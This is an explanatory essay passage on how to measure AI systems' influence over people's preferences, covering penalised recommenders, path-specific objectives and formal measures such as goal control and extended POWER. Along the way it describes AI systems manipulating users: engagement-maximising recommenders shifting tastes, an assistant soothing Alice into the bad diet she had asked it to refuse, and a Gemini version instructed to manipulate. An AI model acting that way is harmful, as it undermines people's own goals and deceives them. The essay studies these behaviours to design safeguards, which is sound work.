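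Carroll and colleagues wanted to compare a recommender's effect with how users' preferences would change naturally. Ideally, the baseline would be how preferences change in a person who could take in all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers used a random recommender as an approximation and called the changes under it *natural preference shifts*. They also used people's initial preferences as a second, cruder baseline.

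In their simulation, each user's taste is a direction on a circle, like the hand of a clock, and so is each item. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match and −1 if they are opposite. The distance between the actual course of a user's tastes and a baseline course is

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb E\big[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{base}}\big].$$

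Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$, $u_t$ is their taste at that step, and $u_t^{\text{base}}$ is the taste they would have had under the baseline. The formula compares the value of the *same item* under the two tastes. Suppose a recommender has moved a user's taste from 130° to 270°, and the user picks an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 under the new taste and $\cos 140° \approx -0.77$ under the old one, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance.

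The measure can miss a change if the item lies between the two tastes. If someone's taste moves from 150° to 90° and they pick an item at 120°, the item has the same value under both tastes, so the distance is zero even though their taste has shifted by 60°.

The simulated users followed a modified version of Bernheim and co-authors' theory of chosen preferences. At each step, they tended to adopt tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, while giving a weight of 0.9 to the tastes they already had. They began with tastes around 130°. Their choices were more predictable near 80° and most predictable near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users in those regions. With random recommendations, their tastes mostly drifted towards 80°. The system that planned for long-term engagement drove them to 270°.

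Carroll and colleagues then trained a penalised system. Its reward for each item was the sum of three values: the item's value under the user's current taste, under their initial taste, and under the taste they would have had with random recommendations. This equals engagement minus a third of each of the two distances, all multiplied by three. The table shows the totals for systems that planned ahead, averaged over 1,000 runs.

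| Value of the chosen items | Unpenalised system | Penalised system |
|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural tastes (random feed) | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised the combined score to about two and a half times its former level. But training rewarded the penalised system for this same score, so the increase shows that the training worked, not that users were better off. The separate rows are more informative, and show that users of the unpenalised system came to enjoy items that had almost no value by their initial tastes.

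The distance from initial tastes fell from 7.57 to −0.93. It can be negative because it compares how much users value their items with how much they would have valued them at the start. Users of the penalised system had come to value theirs slightly less, perhaps because the system kept serving tastes they were leaving behind.

Carroll and colleagues could calculate these figures because they had direct access to their simulated users' tastes. A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen. They used this model to train two more systems and to score them. The model ranked the two correctly, but it gave the unpenalised system a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. An estimate like this could make a harmful recommender look much less harmful than it is.

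The method also needs a correct account of how people choose among items given their tastes, although it still worked when this account was somewhat wrong. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a system could gain by shifting tastes, and they acknowledge that real platforms may differ. The experiment shows that such a penalty can work, but it doesn't measure how much real recommenders change people.

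### Cutting the path through someone's mind

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, stop a system from gaining any reward by changing people, rather than penalising it for doing so. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate interference could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

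Their method starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Ben's feed affects Anna's opinions, her opinions affect her clicks, and her clicks determine the feed's reward. A system has a *control incentive* over her opinions if being able to set them separately would change how much reward it could get. Such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the system's action through her opinions to the reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that a system with an incentive won't necessarily act on it.

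To remove the incentive, Farquhar and colleagues cut the path. They choose a default action $\bar a$ and calculate the reward for any other action $a$ as if the delicate part, $Z$, had developed as it would have under the default:

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

Suppose Ben's feed can show Anna a balanced article or a persuasive one today. She would click on the balanced article with probability 0.6 and on the persuasive one with probability 0.5. If she sees the balanced article, she will click on something tomorrow with probability 0.4. The persuasive one would change her opinions and raise that probability to 0.7. An ordinary system adds up the expected clicks, which come to $0.6+0.4=1.0$ for the balanced article and $0.5+0.7=1.2$ for the persuasive one, and shows her the persuasive article. The new method takes the balanced article as the default and scores tomorrow's click as if her opinions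 hadn't changed. The persuasive article is then worth only $0.5+0.4=0.9$, so the system shows her the balanced one.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the designers calculate its reward as if the person stayed on the path, pushing gains it nothing, and it goes the long way round. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short route. In the same way, Ben's feed would not try to radicalise Anna, but if somebody else radicalised her, it would serve her new tastes.

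The designer still has to choose a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options: simulate what would happen under a policy that the designer trusts, use a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or hold that part at its present value. If the trusted policy were a random feed, the first option would put Anna's support for the toll at 60. The last would hold it at 40.

### Harm without an incentive

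A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. The method protects people only if the system's unintended side effects on them are harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They compare something stable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and others pull them in many directions. They also give a possible counterexample, in which the articles a person finds most interesting happen to be the ones that would radicalise them.

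They tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Cutting the path slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing the recommender's accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Accurate recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly, which in this simulation was enough to change their preferences.

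Experiments also usually can't measure the quantity that the method needs. Suppose today's article also persuades Anna to subscribe to Ben's newsletter. The newsletter affects tomorrow's clicks directly, by reminding her to visit, and indirectly, by changing her opinions. The method counts only the direct effect. To measure this effect, a researcher would have to observe how Anna would behave tomorrow if she had subscribed but her opinions had developed as if she hadn't. No experiment can put her in both conditions at once.

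The problem arises whenever one effect of an action influences the reward both through the delicate part and by another route, which is normal once a system acts over more than one step. In a simulation, researchers can run the same user twice and combine the results. With real people, they need further assumptions that they can't test by experiment, though in some cases milder assumptions would at least narrow the range of possible answers.

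### What later researchers made of the proposals

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both proposals ignore whether people welcome a change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that changed this taste would benefit him. They conclude that "causal analysis alone won't cut it", and that a recommender should learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. It could also ask for consent before showing something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers. They concede that a recommender might bypass this by changing the meta-preferences first.

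Two years later, Carroll and colleagues criticised both approaches, including their own. A system that judges everything by the preferences people would have developed without it gives up the chance to help them develop better ones. Under this rule, a tutor gets no credit for a love of mathematics that the pupil would never otherwise have acquired.

They also doubted that side effects are usually harmless, so under their 2024 definition an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best way of pursuing it changes the person's preferences, even as a by-product. For example, a system rewarded only for acting at random isn't trying to change anyone's preferences, but its objective still creates this incentive if the random behaviour changes them.

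*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes something close to the path cut, for systems that only make predictions. Such a system learns from a fixed set of data, so it gains nothing in that training run by influencing what happens later. The paper warns that selecting versions by how well their predictions came true after release would instead create pressure to steer the world. A forecast can still change its readers' minds, so the question of side effects remains.

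### What measurement can settle

Researchers could fill in most of the table about Anna and the toll by experiment, at least for groups of people like her. They could randomly assign volunteers to Ben's feed, the rival's feed or a random feed, and ask them about the toll a month and a year later. Experiments can also show how much people change when a system has no incentive to change them, and whether a model of users predicts their choices.

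We still have to choose a row of the table, and the purpose of the comparison often determines which one. If Anna is choosing between two feeds, she needs to know how Ben's compares with his rival's. A regulator considering a ban on personalised feeds needs to know what people would read instead.

Whether Ben *wronged* Anna depends partly on what he owed her. If he runs a public broadcaster with a duty to be balanced, the right comparison is with balanced coverage, even if nobody has ever offered her any. This standard would be a moral one even if we could predict her opinions perfectly under every possible feed.

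The technical proposals also involve moral choices, such as giving equal weight to people's initial and natural tastes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is another such choice. In their simulated recommender, they protected users' preferences but not users' loyalty to the platform, assuming that a company may fairly win loyalty through good service. Someone worried about compulsive use of social media might protect loyalty first.

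Stray and colleagues say that no baseline is universally correct or neutral and recommend comparing several algorithms. If the results all point in the same direction, the choice of baseline matters less. In three of Anna's four comparisons, Ben raised her support for the toll. The fourth differs only because his rival would have raised it more.

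## Could a formal measure count influence over another agent's goals?

Once a researcher has chosen a baseline, they can say how far Ben moved Anna's wants on one occasion. A measure of power also has to cover what he could have done but didn't. Three candidates show how far such a measure can get:

- *Goal control* is the number of bits of influence that Ben has over Anna's later goals. It adapts existing measures of influence between artificial agents.
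- *Goal loss* is what Ben's influence costs Anna by the standard of her earlier goals. It is an invented example that combines published ideas.
- *Extended POWER* is Turner and colleagues' formula with Anna's own future wants added to the things she might aim at. This extension is also an invented example.

### Goal control

To measure Ben's influence over Anna's goals, we can take the formula for empowerment and replace the later sensor state with $G'$, the goal that Anna has afterwards:

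$$K=\max_{p(a)} I(A;G')$$

If Ben can reliably make Anna want either tea or coffee, he has 1 bit of influence over her goals. If each attempt makes her want the wrong drink one time in ten, he has $1-H(0.1)\approx 0.53$ bits, where $H(0.1)\approx 0.47$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in ten. Many influencers can push in only one direction. If Anna wants coffee by default and Ben's advertising makes her want tea half the time, he has about 0.32 bits.

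The closest published measure is *transfer empowerment*, the channel capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. Salge and Polani (2017) proposed it in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* as a way to keep a robot at a person's service. In one of their simulations, the robot shuts down for safety whenever the person comes within a set distance, so the person can stop it by stepping towards it. Transfer empowerment from person to robot is therefore higher when the robot is in a ring around the person, and a robot that maximised it would stay near that ring.

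Salge and Polani prefer this direction to the reverse because a robot can make its own reactions more reliable, but people shouldn't have to adjust theirs to suit a robot. They also point out that control over anything two agents share is limited, so a robot that sought more of it would take some away from the person. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) uses transfer empowerment to design computer-game characters, some of which act to minimise another agent's empowerment.

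Ben can affect what Anna senses without affecting any of her decisions, for instance by painting her office. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, therefore measure the capacity from one agent's action to another agent's next *action*, which the other agent has to choose. They add this score to the rewards of cooperating programs so that they learn to respond to each other. They note that the score doesn't depend on whether the response is good.

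*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewards a program for the influence it actually has, not the influence it could have. The reward compares how another program responds to an action with how it would have responded on average over all the actions the first program could have taken. Suppose Ben advertises one day in ten, and Anna orders tea on those days and coffee on the others. By this measure, his influence is $\log_2(1/0.1)\approx 3.32$ bits on a day when he advertises and $\log_2(1/0.9)\approx 0.15$ bits on any other day. His influence averages 0.47 bits, although his capacity is 1 bit.

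In a game about gathering apples, one program trained with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so another program that couldn't see the apple could infer that there was one. Groups trained with this reward collected more apples in total than groups trained without it. Jaques and colleagues concede that a program might also influence others uncooperatively, but they argue that it can't do so through messages. The listener is free to ignore messages and learns only from its own rewards, so they expect it to heed only useful ones. This argument assumes that messages can't change the listener's rewards. If Ben's message changed what Anna wants, she could be glad she had listened even if the message had harmed her.

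None of these measures has a goal as its output. An action is a poor substitute, because Ben can change what Anna orders by crossing out coffee, without changing what she wants. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets the modeller choose which parts of the future state count towards an agent's empowerment, and in principle these could be another agent's wants. However, it warns that the formula for one agent doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

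### Three problems with counting bits

Researchers usually calculate empowerment as if the agent fixed all its actions in advance. Salge and Polani point out that this leaves out reacting to another agent along the way, which is a large part of selling. Suppose exactly one of two claims, one about health and one about prestige, would win Anna over to tea, and each is equally likely to be the right one. If Ben has to guess which one, his claim works half the time, and he has 0.32 bits. If he first asks what she cares about, he can always choose the right claim, and he has 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far, and goal control would need the same change.

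Averages over groups can also hide influence over individuals. In DeepMind's policy experiments, 31% of people who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint after reading the cards, and 49% did after talking to the version of Gemini instructed to manipulate. If we count an opinion about a policy as a goal, and treat the cards and the conversation as the two available actions, the capacity is only about 0.02 bits. But perhaps 18 people in every 100 would cross only after the conversation, and everyone else would respond the same way to both. The choice between cards and conversation would then completely control those 18 people's opinions, which is 1 bit for each of them, or an average of 0.18 bits across all 100. We can't tell from the experiments whether this is the case, because nobody took part in both conditions.

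Finally, bits don't measure whether an influencer gets the result they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who can attain either of two goals 90% of the time. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing each goal produces the other, the person never attains either. But an observer can still learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal from the outcome, as before the rewiring. Likewise, a teacher might find that lessons on novels always make pupils love chess and lessons on chess always make them love novels. This teacher has 1 bit of goal control, the same as a teacher whose lessons work as intended. Individual power could distinguish the two teachers if it scored how well each can attain the goals "my pupil loves novels" and "my pupil loves chess".

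### Goal loss

Goal control treats a change from coffee to tea like a change from medicine to crime. Goal loss takes the importance of the change into account by asking how much worse Anna's later conduct serves the goals she used to have:

$$L=V_{R_0}(\text{without Ben})-V_{R_0}(\text{with Ben})$$

Here $R_0$ is Anna's reward function before Ben influenced her, and each $V_{R_0}$ is the total reward $R_0$ gives to what she goes on to do. Oberman's measure also uses her original reward function, but scores what she could still guarantee herself rather than what she does.

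Parts of this formula already exist in research on artificial agents. *PIMAEX* (2025) separately measures an agent's influence on another agent's actions and on the other's expected reward. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) also measures influence on expected reward, and describes "adversarial power", the most that one agent can reduce another's expected reward. Goal loss differs because it still uses the old reward function after the person's wants have changed, like the initial-reward objective that Carroll and colleagues examined.

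Carroll and colleagues give an example where this matters. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned in training that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries than when it encourages her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up happy with a bad diet. She has lost nothing by the standard of her final goals but a lot by the standard of her earlier ones, and goal loss counts that loss.

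Suppose an honest friend had helped Alice think the matter through, and she had decided she would rather enjoy her food than live longer. If she then ate the same meals, the friend would have the same score as the assistant.

A system that minimised goal loss would also preserve whatever goals people started with. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if the user would later have questioned them.

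Goal loss can miss a complete change in what someone wants if their behaviour stays the same. Suppose Anna helps her neighbours because she cares about them, until a sect leader changes her motive so that she helps them only to please him. Her goal loss is 0 until he tells her to stop. We could detect his influence earlier by calculating the largest loss he *could* cause, as in adversarial power.

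### Extended POWER

Suppose a state includes both what Anna drinks and what she wants to drink. With two drinks and two possible wants, there are four states, such as drinking tea while wanting coffee. If she can bring about any of the four permanently, and each has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, her POWER is 4/5. This is the highest possible score with four states, because Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward in the environment.

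If Ben fixes her wants, she can choose only between the two drinks, and her score falls to 2/3. Her score also falls to 2/3 if he removes coffee but doesn't fix her wants. If he does both, it falls to 1/2.

When the goals concerned only drinks, controlling what Anna wants raised Ben's score without lowering hers. When the goals also include what people want, the same control raises his score and lowers hers, which fits Salge and Polani's point about shared control.

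### Five cases

In each of these cases, Anna has two options and could want either one. The option she first prefers is worth 1 by her earlier goals, and the other is worth 0. The influencer can act or do nothing.

- A good teacher gets Anna, who cares only for computer games, to love novels. She couldn't have acquired the taste alone, and from now on she can cultivate either taste.
- An advertiser turns her from coffee to tea half the time. Her tastes remain as easy for her to change as before.
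- A liar tells her that the coffee machine is broken. She still wants coffee but orders tea.
- An indoctrinator makes her want a life of obedience for good, but leaves her free to walk away at any time.
- A captor locks her in the cellar, and she permanently comes to prefer it to the study.

Suppose we treat positive goal control, positive goal loss or a fall in extended POWER as a sign that someone has wronged her. A dagger marks the verdicts that most people would probably reject.

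| Influencer | Has someone wronged Anna? | Goal control (bits) | Goal loss | Extended POWER, without and with the influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good teacher | No | 1† | 1† | 2/3, 4/5 |
| Advertiser | Disputed | 0.32 | 0.5 | 4/5, 4/5 |
| Liar | Yes | 0† | 1 | 4/5, 4/5† |
| Indoctrinator | Yes | 1 | 1 | 4/5, 2/3 |
| Captor | Yes | 1 | 1 | 4/5, 1/2 |

The teacher and the indoctrinator have the same goal control, since both reliably change what Anna wants, and the same goal loss, since both lead her to do things she once saw no point in. Raising the threshold for what counts as a wrong wouldn't distinguish them, because it would affect both equally.

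Goal control misses the lie because Anna wants coffee throughout. We could add her beliefs to the output, but then anyone who told her the truth about the machine would also get a positive score. Extended POWER misses the lie for the same reason POWER missed the lie about the lock. If we score the plan she would actually follow, her score falls to 2/3.

All three measures give the right result for the captor, but goal loss measures the effect of the lock, so it would still be 1 if Anna had gone on hating the cellar. Goal control would be 0 if she had never adapted, since the captor would have changed none of her wants. Her extended POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when she loses the ability to choose what to want. So none of the three measures counts her contentment in the captor's favor, as a score that followed her goals would.

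Only extended POWER distinguishes the teacher from the indoctrinator, but this depends on which tastes the descriptions assume Anna can cultivate. If she could have acquired a love of novels on her own, and the teacher's lessons made it permanent, the teacher would score the same as the indoctrinator. An indoctrinator whose followers could later drop their new wants would score the same as the advertiser. The measure therefore detects whether wants can still change. Making wants permanent is plausibly part of what is wrong with indoctrination, but it can't be all of it. A parent who comes to love a child permanently also loses the ability to want otherwise, and hardly anyone would call that a loss of power.

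### Who is choosing Anna's wants?

A deeper objection to extended POWER is that the agent in the calculation pursues a randomly drawn goal, whatever Anna actually wants. This is harmless when the goals concern rooms or drinks, because we can imagine Anna with a different goal. But if the goal is to drink tea while wanting coffee, the Anna in the calculation makes herself want coffee and then orders tea. She has two sets of wants, and the ones in the state have no effect on what she does. The randomly drawn goal determines both her actions and those wants, which makes it hard to see whose goal it is.

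One could interpret the drawn goal as a want about wants, such as a smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes. People do have such goals, and some attain them. But Ben can influence these higher wants too, so the state would have to include them, and then something else would have to choose them. Each extra layer with two possible values doubles the number of outcomes, which raises Anna's score from 4/5 to 8/9 and then to 16/17. Adding layers also shrinks the drop in her score when Ben fixes one of them, from 0.13 with one layer of wants to 0.09 with two and 0.05 with three.

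We could instead require Anna to act on the wants in the state. Suppose she wants coffee and can't change this. If coffee is on the order form, she will have it, so only one outcome is possible and her score is 1/2. Removing tea leaves her score at 1/2, and so does making her want tea. The score now depends so heavily on her actual wants that it doesn't fall when she loses an option. This is the defect that led Berlin to count doors.

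Heitzig and Potham's individual power gives a better answer when combined with a model of how well people can change their own tastes. Suppose Anna can have either coffee or tea and now wants coffee. She would always succeed if she tried to keep her taste for coffee, but only half the time if she tried to acquire a taste for tea. If the goals are the four combinations of the drink she gets and the drink she wants, and $\zeta=2$, her power is $\log_2(1+1+0.25+0.25)\approx 1.32$ bits. If Ben fixes her wants, her power is 1 bit.

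Researchers could estimate such chances by asking volunteers to try to acquire a taste, so the calculation needn't assume a mysterious chooser. But if Anna couldn't have changed her taste herself, she has 1 bit whether or not Ben fixes it. Many of our deepest wants are probably like this. Nobody chose their first language or whom they loved as a small child. The measure shows no loss even if somebody else decides such wants.

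### Detecting, sizing and judging influence

The verdicts in the table combine three tasks: detecting whether Ben's actions make any difference to what Anna wants, measuring how large that difference is, and judging whether he wronged her.

Goal control is the right tool for detecting influence over wants. It is zero exactly when the chances of her having each goal are the same whatever Ben does, so it is correctly positive for the good teacher. It doesn't require a baseline, because it compares all of Ben's possible actions with one another. Measuring how much he influenced her on a particular day does require one. Detecting a lie requires a separate measure of her beliefs.

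The size of an agent's influence over another's goals depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose Ben can make Anna prefer any of four kinds of tea, which differ in value by at most 0.1 according to her earlier goals. A sect can either leave her alone or make her give up her family, which would be a loss of 1 by those same goals. Ben has 2 bits of goal control and the sect has 1, but the largest loss he can cause is a tenth of the sect's. Neither ranking is mistaken. A company that wants to know how finely it can steer its customers needs the measure in bits, while Anna's family would care more about the loss.

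Judging the influence requires information that none of the three formulas contains, such as whether the influencer told the truth, whether Anna agreed to the influence, and what the influencer owed her. Adding wants to the state doesn't supply this information. Carroll and colleagues' examples of Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's personal trainer have the same rewards and transitions, so the formulas would score them the same.

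Keeping the tasks separate matters most when an AI system acts on a score. A system that avoided all goal control would never teach anyone to love novels. One that kept Anna's extended POWER high would have a reason to keep her tastes easy to change, which might make them easier for Ben to change too.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using one of their measures only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for a measurement corrupts the measurement. The measure compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain it by chance. Suppose half the users of an ordering assistant arrive wanting tea and half wanting coffee, and the assistant persuades them all to order tea. Only half get the drink they came for, the same as by chance, so the measure is 0 bits. It would be 1 bit if everyone had received the drink they first wanted. A broken coffee machine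 would also produce a score of 0, so a low score indicates a problem without identifying its cause.

The calculation assumes that each person's goal stays the same during the interaction and doesn't depend on what the assistant does. To use it here, a company would have to ask people what they want before they talk to the assistant, because afterwards they would all say they had wanted tea and got it.
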